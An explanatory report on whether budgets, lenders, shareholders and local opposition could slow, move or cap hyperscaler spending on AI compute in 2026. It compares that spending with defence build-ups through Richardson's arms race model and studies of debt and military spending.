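# Whether fiscal and public-opinion limits constrain AI compute investment

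## Who pays for AI compute, and what could stop them

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it sits in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta build their own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity.

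Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, account for most of the construction. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out AI chips and rely heavily on borrowing. The market-research firm Synergy Research Group puts CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fastest growing, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

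The four biggest spenders alone expect to spend more than $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. Whether tight budgets, wary lenders or an unwilling public could limit this spending depends on who funds it and who bears the costs, because each group can withhold something different.

### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. Here it covers data centres, AI chips, networking cables and backup generators (Day and Bang, 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*).

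Chips and the machines around them take the larger share of spending. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) gave a similar split, with roughly two thirds for short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest for long-lived ones. Much of the chip money goes to Nvidia, which took in about $60 billion from hyperscalers in a single quarter, according to the German stock-market article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

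The industry often measures data centres by how much electricity they can draw. One gigawatt would serve about 750,000 American households, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and Oracle plans to add seven over the next few years.

Hyperscaler capex includes spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and some of the processors that Microsoft buys run ordinary software. The totals below are therefore an upper bound on these four companies' own spending on AI assets, though the totals exclude some rented capacity that the accounting leaves out.

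### How much, and why the totals differ

Companies tell investors in advance roughly what they expect to spend. Fitzgerald compiled this guidance for 2026 at three points in the year (in billions of dollars):

| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
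| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to an April 2026 count by the *Financial Times*. *Технологичните компании ще похарчат 725 млрд. долара за изкуствен интелект* (banker.bg, 2026) relays that count and puts the planned increase at 77%.

Other totals differ mostly because of two choices, the first of which is which companies to count. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion by taking the top of each company's range and adding as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Murugaboopathy (2026), in an analysis for Reuters, counts Oracle as the fifth company instead of SpaceX.

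The other choice is how to count leases. Under accounting rules, one test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's useful life. The tenant has in substance bought the asset in instalments, and Microsoft counts the lease as capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and Microsoft leaves it out. The treatment of leases can change quarterly figures by billions. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, against about $203 billion in *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*. Most of the gap comes from Microsoft, at $45.2 billion in Fitzgerald's count and $39.4 billion in the other, and finance leases are the most likely reason.

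Lease accounting also explains a fall in Microsoft's capex guidance that did not reflect restraint. In July the company lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease, which used to cover a building's whole assumed life, now covered only 60% of it, so more of the company's future leases would count as operating leases and be excluded from capex. Microsoft lowered its 2026 figure to about $175 billion for this reason alone and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. It cut the figure again in October, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A fall in guidance is therefore evidence of fiscal or public-opinion limits only if accounting changes and supply delays don't explain it.

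### The payers and their brakes

The first source of money is the companies' own operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before capital expenditure. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's operations brought in $55.4 billion and the company paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, leaving $19.6 billion in free cash flow. (Its headline capex was higher, at $41 billion, because it also includes finance leases.) In the same quarter, Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $31.86 billion and capex of $31.08 billion, leaving $784 million.

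A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the gap from reserves, borrowing or share sales, so earnings limit its spending only if it cannot or will not use those sources. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in a record $542.9 billion of operating cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Murugaboopathy, though their capex was slightly higher. Much of this cash comes from sources other than AI sales. Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion third-quarter revenue from advertising, according to the German analysis *Meta-Aktie* (2026), so advertisers are paying for a good part of its data centres.

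Shareholders fund AI compute mostly by receiving less cash from the companies they own. Companies can return spare cash to shareholders by paying dividends or buying back their own shares. Murugaboopathy found that the five companies returned 9.3% of their operating cash in the first nine months of 2026, down from 27.4% a year earlier, and cut buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Some shareholders also put in new money through Alphabet's share sales, which raised about $12.4 billion in the third quarter.

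Shareholders who dislike the spending on AI can vote against the directors or sell their shares, and they have been selling. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of concerns about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and that only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

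Events earlier in the year are a reason to be cautious about that forecast. Day and Bang reported that in late January Microsoft announced a 66% rise in quarterly capital spending and suffered the second-largest one-day loss of market value of any stock. In early February Alphabet's plan also worried investors, and Amazon's shares tumbled when it announced that it would spend $200 billion. By July all three companies expected to spend more. Meta is also making it harder for investors to discipline the company. From January it will have a class of listed shares without votes, which lets it raise money without diluting chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's control.

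Lenders supply the rest of the private money. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter and Alphabet $29 billion. A lender can refuse to lend, ask for collateral, or charge a higher credit spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark. This should affect neoclouds most, because they have no advertising or software business to fall back on. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could also raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

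Governments help pay for AI compute when they give data centres tax breaks, buy compute for public use, or guarantee loans that would otherwise carry higher interest rates. They may stop by choice or because they have reached a fiscal limit, the point at which revenue, debt or budget rules prevent further public spending. Hyperscalers finance their spending mainly from earnings and private capital, so a fiscal limit directly constrains only the part that depends on public help. Governments can also regulate or forbid construction, regardless of their budgets.

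Ratepayers and residents bear burdens they did not choose. If a utility builds lines and power stations for a data centre and spreads the cost across all its customers, ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated electricity prices, fund part of the project without buying anything from it. People who live nearby may compete with it for water and power. Day and Bang describe tight energy supplies, worries about higher prices for other users, and conflict between developers and communities. Ratepayers and residents have no shares to sell or loans to call in, so they have to act politically through utility regulators, planning boards, ballots, and moratoriums, which are temporary legal halts on approving or building a kind of project.

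### Slowing, moving and capping

Suppose one of these groups does apply its brake. What happens to the total?

Growth in spending may only slow. If the four companies' spending grew by another 77%, it would go from about $725 billion in 2026 to about $1.28 trillion in 2027. At half that growth rate, it would reach the same level about nine months later. This is an illustration, not a forecast, although several banks expect AI-related capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027. A nine-month delay might matter a good deal to someone who wants time for safety research or legislation, but it would not cap spending.

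Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that the company could adjust its spending quickly if demand changed. She said Microsoft would order fewer processors, which are the largest part of the cost and have fairly short lead times, and could also stagger the timing of buildings. Alphabet's accounts suggest that it would find it harder to cut spending quickly. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, Fitzgerald notes. That is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate, though the commitments also cover energy and inventory. Contracts like these may keep a company's spending rising for some time after its executives want it to stop.

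Spending can also move between places and between balance sheets. If one county refuses a data centre, the developer can try another county, state or country. Meta has taken a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors put up the remaining 80%, roughly $33 billion. If shareholders pressed Meta to cut its capex, arrangements like this would let it report a lower figure while the same buildings went up.

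This effect is the most likely to mislead an observer, because when a project is cancelled or a company's capex falls, the limit appears to have worked. The observer would have to count investment across the country or the whole industry to see that the total had not changed. Some projects that move are also slowed, since the second-best site may have less power available or take longer to connect.

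A cap is a level that total spending does not exceed while the brake holds, even though some companies want to spend more. It is a much stronger claim than the other two because the alternatives must also be closed. One company reaching its limit does not cap the industry. Oracle, for instance, expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then fall, when it plans to fund its growth without outside money. But Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all expect to spend more in 2027.

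Local residents seem best placed to shift spending to other places, while lenders and shareholders seem best placed to slow it. Capping the total probably requires either a national government or a general loss of confidence among investors, because under any narrower limit the money could go elsewhere.

### Why compare it with defence budgets

AI investment at this scale is only a few years old, too recent to show how fiscal limits and public opinion affect it. Defence spending offers decades of annual budgets from many countries, which researchers have used to test separately whether debt, public opinion and the burden of existing arms slow further arming. The motives are also similar. A government in an arms race buys weapons partly because its rival is buying them, and accepts costs it would otherwise refuse. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, says of the four big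 AI spenders that "none of them is willing to lose". The sums are now of the same order, with the United States spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, but similar size alone would not make the comparison sound.

Railways are the obvious alternative to defence as a historical comparison. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a boom in railway investment ended in a financial panic. Defence is the better guide to public opinion and rivalry, but railways sold a service, as data centres do, and are probably the better guide to what would remain after a bust.

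The main difference is that compute, unlike a missile, can earn revenue. The owner of a chip in a data centre can rent it out by the hour and put the income towards the next chip. According to Synergy figures reported by TelecomTV, customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and around a third of that went on AI-specific services. That third is about $56 billion, while four companies' capex in the same quarter was more than $210 billion. These figures are not directly comparable, since the assets will last for years and the companies use much of their compute for their own products. But they suggest that AI revenue, though growing fast, does not yet cover this spending.

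Findings about arms races therefore do not apply directly to AI compute. When revenue keeps up with spending, a larger stock of chips makes further buying easier, whereas a larger stock of weapons makes it harder. When revenue falls behind, the financial burden builds up much as it does with weapons, and the defence research becomes more relevant. Companies that depend on revenue also face a limit that defence ministries do not, because customers can leave and taxpayers mostly cannot. There was little sign of customers pulling back in mid-2026. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut the AI budget.

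## Cost as a brake in Richardson's model of arms races

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) gave the idea that existing arms make further arming harder its standard mathematical form. Richardson was a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, where he began to describe the causes of war in equations. He published a first version of his arms race model in 1919. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, it reached a wider audience only when his book *Arms and Insecurity* was published posthumously in 1960.

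Richardson's model gives an exact condition for when cost stops an arms race rather than only slowing it.

### The equations

Two rival countries hold x and y units of arms. Richardson wrote the rate at which each level changes over time as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky stands for fear. The more arms the second country has, the faster the first adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The constant g stands for what Richardson called grievance, a hostility that would exist even if neither side had weapons. The second equation has the same parts, with l for the reaction and h for the grievance.

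The term −ax is the brake on a country's arms growth, where x is the amount of arms it holds. The fatigue coefficients, a and b, set the strength of the brake for each of the two countries. Nikolaidou (1999), in *Defence Spending and Economic Growth*, quotes Richardson's explanation that each group has a constant tendency to cut its arms "in order to economise expenditure and effort". Fatigue therefore covers both the money that arms cost and the weariness of the people who pay for them. If a is 0.3, each unit of arms a country already holds reduces the rate at which it adds more by 0.3 units a year.

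The equations leave out a country's income, debts and interest payments. Nikolaidou calls the lack of a budget constraint a major problem with the model, and economists have tended to deal with it by adding national income as a variable. Richardson saw the equations as a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", not as a theory of careful budgeting.

### How strong the brake has to be

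The race comes to rest when neither level is changing. Setting both rates to zero gives:

ax = ky + g

by = lx + h

From the second line, y = (lx + h)/b. Putting that into the first line and multiplying through by b gives abx = klx + kh + bg, and so:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

The same steps give y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If grievances are positive, both numerators are positive, so the solutions are possible levels of arms only if ab is greater than kl.

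The same condition decides whether the race settles there. If the first country adds one unit, the second will want l/b extra units, the amount at which its extra fatigue offsets its extra fear. The first country then wants k/a extra units for each of those, so one full round turns one unit into kl/(ab) units. If that number is below one, the rounds shrink and the process dies out, and if it is above one, they grow. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) derives the same condition formally from the rates at which disturbances to the system grow or shrink.

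A symmetric case shows how much the result depends on the margin between fatigue and reaction. If both countries have a reaction coefficient k of 0.2, a grievance g of 10 and the same fatigue coefficient a, the formula simplifies to g/(a − k). These numbers are only illustrative.

| Fatigue (a) | Equilibrium for each side | Path over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100 | The gap to equilibrium halves about every 7 years |
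| 0.25 | 200 | The gap halves about every 14 years |
| 0.20 | None | Each side adds 10 units a year indefinitely |
| 0.15 | None | Yearly additions keep growing, and the growth rate approaches 5% |

Fatigue, the model's brake, caps the race only if it outweighs the reaction to the rival. Reducing it by a sixth, from 0.3 to 0.25, doubles the level at which the race settles, and reducing it by a third, to 0.2, removes the cap. Weaker fatigue still slows the race: at 0.15, growth would approach 5% a year, compared with 20% with no fatigue.

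Because the condition depends on the product of the two fatigue coefficients, strong fatigue in one country can restrain both. If a stays at 0.3 and b falls to 0.15, then ab is 0.045, which still exceeds kl at 0.04, so the race settles even though the second country's fatigue is weaker than its reaction. The levels are very high, though, at 700 units for the first country and 1,000 for the second.

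The results so far assume that each side reacts to how many arms the other has. Beckmann and colleagues also analyze a version where each side reacts to how fast the other is adding them. Whether the race settles then doesn't depend on fatigue. It settles if each side answers an extra unit with less than one unit of its own, though fatigue still affects how long that takes. Beckmann and colleagues find this result more plausible than Richardson's original one. If they are right, cost matters less to whether a race escalates without limit than the table suggests.

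### Fitting the equations to real rivals

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two alliances that went to war in 1914. Their spending had grown exponentially since 1908, as the model predicts when fatigue is too weak to restrain it, and he took this as support. Smith explains that very different causes would produce the same curve. Each country's arms industry might have been pushing up military spending regardless of the enemy, or both sides might have been responding to a third country.

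Even if the model is right, researchers can learn little about fatigue from total spending. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces Richardson's equation for the two sides' combined budgets, in which the fatigue coefficient a appears only in k − a, where k is the reaction coefficient. A total growing at close to 5% a year therefore fits a reaction of 0.2 with fatigue of 0.15 as well as it fits a reaction of 0.05 with no fatigue. To separate the two, researchers have to measure how each country's spending responds to its own past level and to its rival's.

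Researchers have tried to estimate the model's coefficients for many pairs of countries. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, reviewed the methods and results and concluded that theory gives little reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant, and that in the empirical work they largely do not. A fatigue coefficient estimated in one decade may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

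India and Pakistan fit Richardson's model best. Smith, summarising the review, reports fairly good evidence of a stable action-reaction process in their military spending from 1962 to 1997. The process seems to have broken down after that, about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Even this case is disputed. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) mentions an alternative analysis by the political scientist Oren, based on how hostile the two countries were to each other, in which the apparent race disappears. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Arms "Race" in South Asia* (2012) argues from missile tests since 1998 that the two countries have very different goals and are not matching each other step by step. That argument concerns missiles in a later period, so it does not overturn the fit for 1962–97, but it makes the pair harder to treat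 as a textbook race.

Nikolaidou reports that researchers could not find an action-reaction pattern even in the spending of the United States and the Soviet Union. She suggests that internal causes may have driven both budgets.

Greece and Turkey have been studied more than most pairs of countries, and Nikolaidou estimated their fatigue coefficients for 1960–96. She fitted Richardson's equations to spending in dollars, then to its logarithm (which compares percentage changes), and then again with an adjustment for 1975, the year after Turkey invaded Cyprus. The last two columns show products of her coefficients, which are used to check the stability condition.

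| Version | Greek reaction (k) | Greek fatigue (a) | Turkish reaction (l) | Turkish fatigue (b) | ab | kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0072 | 0.0044 |
| Logarithms | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.0088 | 0.0026 |
| Logarithms, adjusted for 1975 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.00004 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the brake always outweighs the arms race, since ab is larger than kl in every case. But none of the fatigue estimates is reliably different from zero. They are between 1.0 and 1.9 times their standard errors, and the usual threshold is about 2. Nikolaidou puts the threshold nearer 3 for a closely related version of the model. Adjusting for a single year cuts the estimate of Turkish fatigue by more than half. Nikolaidou also warns that both countries' spending drifts over time in a way that can make unrelated series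 look connected.

Studies using better statistics still did not support Richardson's model. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' spending was linked in the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations require. Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000), in *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, instead modelled each country as choosing every year between a high and a low share of national output for defence. They found that the data from 1958 to 1997 were consistent with each country switching independently, and they rejected the hypothesis that either one copied its rival's previous choice. A country had an 86% to 96% chance of staying at the same level the next year, which they attribute to political and bureaucratic inertia.

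Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith also found little reaction to rivals in a larger sample of 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. Rivals' military spending had a small effect on a country's own, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while spending rose almost in proportion to national income. If income matters this much, a cost term that depends only on the stock of arms omits much of what determines whether a country can afford them.

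There is a deeper difficulty with measuring fatigue, which is that the coefficient might not be fatigue at all. Smith gives two other readings of a: bureaucratic inertia, and the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. To see how much this matters, suppose that a country wants cy + d units of arms and closes a fraction s of the gap each year. Then:

dx/dt = s(cy + d − x) = scy − sx + sd

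This is Richardson's equation with a = s, k = sc and g = sd. A researcher would report s as the fatigue coefficient, but a higher s means that the country reaches its target sooner, however high the target is. An estimate of 0.1 could therefore mean that voters are tired of paying or that shipyards are slow. If both countries behave like this, s cancels out of the stability condition, which depends only on how much each country wants for every unit its rival holds.

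The research supports Richardson's logic much better than it supports any particular estimate of fatigue. His equations are poorly suited to detecting an effect of cost on arming, so the research does not rule one out. Studies of public debt and public opinion test the two parts of fatigue more directly.

### From weapons to chips

Both Smith and Beckmann et al. discuss armies and hostile states, so applying their results to AI compute is an inference. Each point below combines something from their work with a claim they did not make.

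Let x be the compute a company owns, and let g be its wish to expand for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as customer demand. Even if x were capped, the company would still have to spend money replacing old servers. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so a company like it would have to replace about a sixth of them every year to keep x constant.

Revenue changes the brake itself. Suppose that each unit of compute earns enough, after electricity and other running costs, to pay for r new units a year. The first equation becomes:

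dx/dt = ky − (a − r)x + g

In the symmetric case with a at 0.3 and r at 0, both companies settle at 100 units. If r is 0.05, they settle at 200. If r is 0.1, their stocks grow without limit, even though their costs have not changed. If r exceeds 0.3, the fatigue term changes sign, and each company's existing stock leads it to buy more even without a rival.

This extension does not come from the arms race literature, but it follows from the fact that owners can rent out chips. Today r seems unlikely to be that high, because AI-specific cloud revenue is still well below the largest companies' capex. Advertising and software profits pay for much of the difference. If those profits are a fixed sum each year, they belong in g, where they raise the level at which the race settles but don't affect whether it settles. Neoclouds have no such income, so a single fatigue coefficient for the whole industry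 would be misleading.

Stability also depends on the number of rivals. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable as a group even when each pair would be stable on its own. In the symmetric example, with fatigue at 0.3 and a reaction of 0.2, any two companies settle at 100 units. With a third, each company reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 0.4, which is more than its fatigue, so all three grow without limit. With four companies, fatigue would have to exceed 0.6 for the group to be stable.

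That calculation assumes that each company reacts separately to every rival's total. If each company only tries to keep up with the average or the leader, adding competitors changes little. Some companies also have a reason to build less when another company builds a data centre. Beckmann and colleagues allow for negative reactions between allies, because one ally's weapons let the other save money, and a developer that can rent from a hyperscaler is in a similar position. Governments also react, particularly to China, and may loosen the brake on companies through subsidies or easier permits.

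It is also unclear whether companies respond to the size of a rival's stock or to its latest increase. Hyperscalers publish their spending plans, so their rivals can easily respond to increases. If they do, the second version of the model may suit them better, and the most important question is whether they respond to a rival's extra billion by adding more or less than a billion of their own. Nobody in the arms race literature has estimated this for compute. The joint rise in company guidance during 2026 doesn't provide an estimate either, because all the companies may have been responding to the same customers. Richardson had the same identification problem with 1914.

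Larger buyers may also gain advantages that smaller ones cannot match. Smith describes an argument by the economists Brito and Intriligator that Richardson's approach should be abandoned because some military technologies have increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. A race with such technologies can have several equilibria, some high and some low. If compute also has increasing returns, a temporary shortage of money could have a lasting effect by moving the industry from a high equilibrium to a low one. It could equally leave the biggest company further ahead. Richardson's equations have at most one equilibrium, so they cannot represent either outcome.

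Richardson's model fits credit worst. Its brake tightens smoothly, in proportion to x, whereas a lender might charge a company only slightly more for years and then refuse to lend at all. Smith, Sola and Spagnolo point out that a linear model of this kind cannot produce a sharp rise or fall unless something outside it jumps first, and that jumps are very common in arms race data. Extending their point to a credit crisis is an inference.

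Here x is annual spending. Suppose that two matched companies each spend 300 a year, with a reaction of 0.2, a g of 10 and fatigue of 0.15. Each is raising its spending at a rate of 25 a year. If lenders then withdraw and fatigue jumps to 0.4 for both, each company's spending initially falls at a rate of 50 a year and approaches a new equilibrium of 50. A researcher who fitted one constant fatigue coefficient to the whole period would get a value between 0.15 and 0.4, which would fit neither period.

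A switching model like the one for Greece and Turkey would handle this better, but estimating it requires data that include several switches. The Greek and Turkish data covered 40 years, while the AI boom is young and investment has mostly gone up. Estimates from the boom alone would tend to make the brake look weak. Richardson thought that runaway growth could end in war, and Smith adds that in principle it could end in bankruptcy instead. For a company, bankruptcy is more likely, but the equations don't specify the level of spending at which it would happen.

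## Debt, deficits and budget rules as brakes on defence spending

Richardson's fatigue coefficient combines the cost of arms with people's weariness of paying for them. Researchers can use public debt to study the cost alone, because governments publish what they owe. If cost limits military spending, governments that owe more should later spend less on their armed forces than they otherwise would.

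### Does debt restrain arming, or does arming create debt?

Whether debt restrains military spending and whether military spending adds to debt are separate questions, but researchers often use the same data to study both. A government that borrows to buy tanks raises its military spending and its debt together. A researcher comparing countries will then find high debt alongside high military spending, even if debt is holding that spending down.

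An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose every government spends 0.02% of GDP less on defence for each percentage point of debt it carries. A safe country would spend 2% of GDP if it had no debt. It has debt of 40% of GDP, so it spends 1.2%. A threatened country would spend 5%, but years of borrowing for arms have left it with debt of 90%, so it spends 3.2%. The threatened country has 50 points more debt and spends 2 points more on defence. A simple comparison gives:

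(3.2 − 1.2)/(90 − 40) = +0.04

The true effect of debt is −0.02. The difference in threat has added 3/50, or 0.06, and reversed the sign.

It is also hard to test whether deficits restrain defence spending, because an extra billion for defence adds a billion to the same year's deficit unless the government raises taxes or cuts something else. Many researchers therefore compare this year's spending with last year's debt, which this year's purchases can't have caused. This only partly solves the problem, because a country that feels threatened this year probably felt threatened last year too and had already started borrowing.

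The evidence that military spending raises debt is fairly consistent. Caruso and Di Domizio (2015) review several studies in *Military Spending and Budget Deficits*. Alexander (2013) found that debt rose with military spending in the high-income members of NATO, with coefficients between 1.85 and 2.72 depending on the sample. Paleologou (2013) found a coefficient of 1.4 for 25 European countries between 1996 and 2009. Caruso and Di Domizio's own analysis of 13 European countries from 1988 to 2013 found that their debts were higher when the United States spent a larger share of its GDP on defence. If European governments follow American defence spending, US decisions may account for some of their debt.

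### Whether indebted countries spend less

The most recent estimate for NATO as a whole comes from *Deficits and Defense* (Dobranschi and Pîrvuţ, 2026), which covers member countries from 2000 to 2021 and finds that deficits and military spending rose together. Reverse causation, with military spending increasing deficits, would produce the same pattern. The relationship became less stable at high deficits. Personnel spending rose when deficits were moderate and fell when they were large, which could mean that fiscal pressure affects what a ministry pays for before it affects its total spending.

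In a master's thesis, *France, Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom*, Schoettelndreyer (2011) studied military spending in NATO and OECD countries between 1975 and 2009. Spending was still rising in the year after a deficit, but there were signs that it was lower two or three years later. That delay is plausible, since ministries sign procurement contracts years in advance. In the four countries in the title, deficits seemed to restrain military budgets more in the decade after the Cold War than after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The evidence is tentative, but it is consistent with deficits restraining military spending less when governments feel threatened.

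In *European NATO Fiscal Space before and under the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Kutasi, Marton and Waszkiewicz (2025) asked more directly whether governments need fiscal space to increase defence spending, meaning room to spend more without endangering the public finances. They analysed data on 25 European NATO members for 2015–2023, using earlier values of the variables to reduce bias from reverse causation. Each extra percentage point of debt was associated with $11.18 more military spending per person the following year. Average spending was $489 per person, so ten extra points of debt would be associated with an increase of about 23% of the average.

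This is weak evidence that debt makes countries arm. Governments borrowed heavily during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, then rearmed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The published equation has no term for shocks that hit every country in the same year, so its estimate of debt's effect could include some of that rearmament. Kutasi and colleagues also interpret their results inconsistently. They conclude in one place that a rise in debt can reduce military spending, the opposite of their coefficient, and in another that borrowing lets governments arm without cutting anything else.

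Their measure of threat, the Global Peace Index, had no detectable effect either. The index covers much besides the danger of war, and they conclude that researchers still need a better indicator. In their 2021 data, the Baltic and eastern Balkan countries spent $386 per person on defence, compared with $1,063 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain. Insuring government debt against default cost 59 basis points for the first group and 10 for the second. The countries nearest to Russia therefore had the most catching up to do and paid more for credit, though their debts averaged only 36% of GDP.

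DiGiuseppe (2015), in *Guns, Butter, and Debt*, argued that creditworthy governments can avoid choosing between military and civilian spending, at least for a while, because they can borrow for both. Governments with poor credit have to choose. On this account, poor credit can strongly limit defence spending even in a country with little debt, and a large debt need not limit it while the country's credit is good.

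Governments may also stop borrowing before lenders force them to. Kutasi and colleagues cite work by the economists Christina and David Romer on how countries responded to financial crises over four decades. Countries that entered a crisis with less debt stimulated their economies more, and debt influenced policymakers' decisions even beyond its effect on their access to markets. This shows that such caution exists, but it doesn't show how strong the caution is when the danger is military.

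A single coefficient is also accurate only if a fall in income or threat undoes the effect of a rise. But Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde (2017) found in *What Goes Up, Must Come Down?* that growth and threat have asymmetric effects on military spending. An estimate from years of growth may therefore be a poor guide to military spending in a recession.

### Guns and butter

Military and social spending can rise together if debt doesn't force a choice between them, and in the United States they often have. The political scientist Bruce Russett tested whether increases in military spending came at the expense of federal health and education spending from 1941 to 1979, and found no systematic trade-off (*Defense expenditures and national well-being*, 2015, a reprint of work from the Reagan years). The Reagan administration was an exception, raising military spending sharply while cutting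 health and education.

The relationship between military spending and transfers such as pensions and benefits seems to depend on economic conditions. In *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025) found that in the United States since the Second World War, cuts in military spending during expansions led to lasting increases in transfers, helped by growing tax revenue. In downturns, military spending and transfers rose together, and the government typically borrowed to pay for them. This is nearly the reverse of what a simple budget constraint would predict, since money is scarcest in a downturn.

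Other countries may face a harder choice between military and other spending. Douch and Solomon (2016), in *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data*, studied 11 middle powers, including Canada, Italy and Sweden, from 1961 to 2014. In the long run, a 1% rise in other government spending was associated with a 0.36% to 1.21% fall in military spending, depending on how they measured threat. In the short run, the two moved in the same direction.

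Spending adjusted slowly. In the version that measured threat by the size of nuclear arsenals, it closed about 9% of the gap to its long-run level each year, so half the gap would remain after about seven years. A government could therefore complete a build-up before the trade-off had much effect. The trade-off was also not statistically significant when Douch and Solomon analysed the Cold War and the years after it separately, so it isn't a firm result.

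Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that governments can pay for arms only by cutting social spending. *Guns, Butter, and Growth* (2020) argues that leaders differ in how they prefer to pay for arms, and that researchers have to estimate spending, taxes, debt, the money supply and growth together. A study that compares only military and health budgets would find no trade-off if the government had borrowed to cover the extra military spending.

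### How governments paid for past build-ups

Economic models differ on how a government should pay for a defence build-up. In Robert Barro's model, the government borrows for a short build-up and relies more on taxes for a long one, so that tax rates never jump. In a model by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, the government borrows the whole amount in either case, and bondholders bear much of the cost through lower returns.

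The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) that military spending in a typical boom rises by about 2.7 percentage points of GDP over two and a half years, and that governments borrow about two thirds of the increase. Higher revenue and cuts elsewhere have to cover the rest. According to IMF slides on the same research (2026), revenue grows over time, and cuts or reallocation play a major role in one boom in four.

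Marzian and Trebesch (2025), in *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?*, identified 113 build-ups in 22 countries between 1870 and 2020, excluding the two world wars. The average build-up lasted five years and raised military spending by about 1.5 percentage points of GDP. They report the average change in each budget item rather than the share of the cost it covered.

| | Borrowing | Taxes | Cuts to other spending |
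|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, up to 164 countries, 1946–2024 | About two thirds of the increase | Contribute more in later years | Major role in a quarter of booms |
| Marzian and Trebesch, 22 countries, 1870–2020 | A main source, and more dominant in larger build-ups | A main source | Rare; other spending grew on average |

Both results in the last column could be true, even though they seem to conflict. Civilian spending can grow on average even if one government in four cuts it. The IMF's sample also includes many poorer countries, which may find it harder to borrow.

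*Guns and Butter*, a follow-up paper by Marzian and Trebesch (2026), covers 114 defence spending booms and separates wartime from peacetime ones. Governments paid for wartime booms mainly with debt and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. The Korean War is the exception among large wars, as the United States paid for it mostly through taxes. The average tax rate on capital rose by more than 10 percentage points to 62%, and the rate on labour rose from 16% to 20%.

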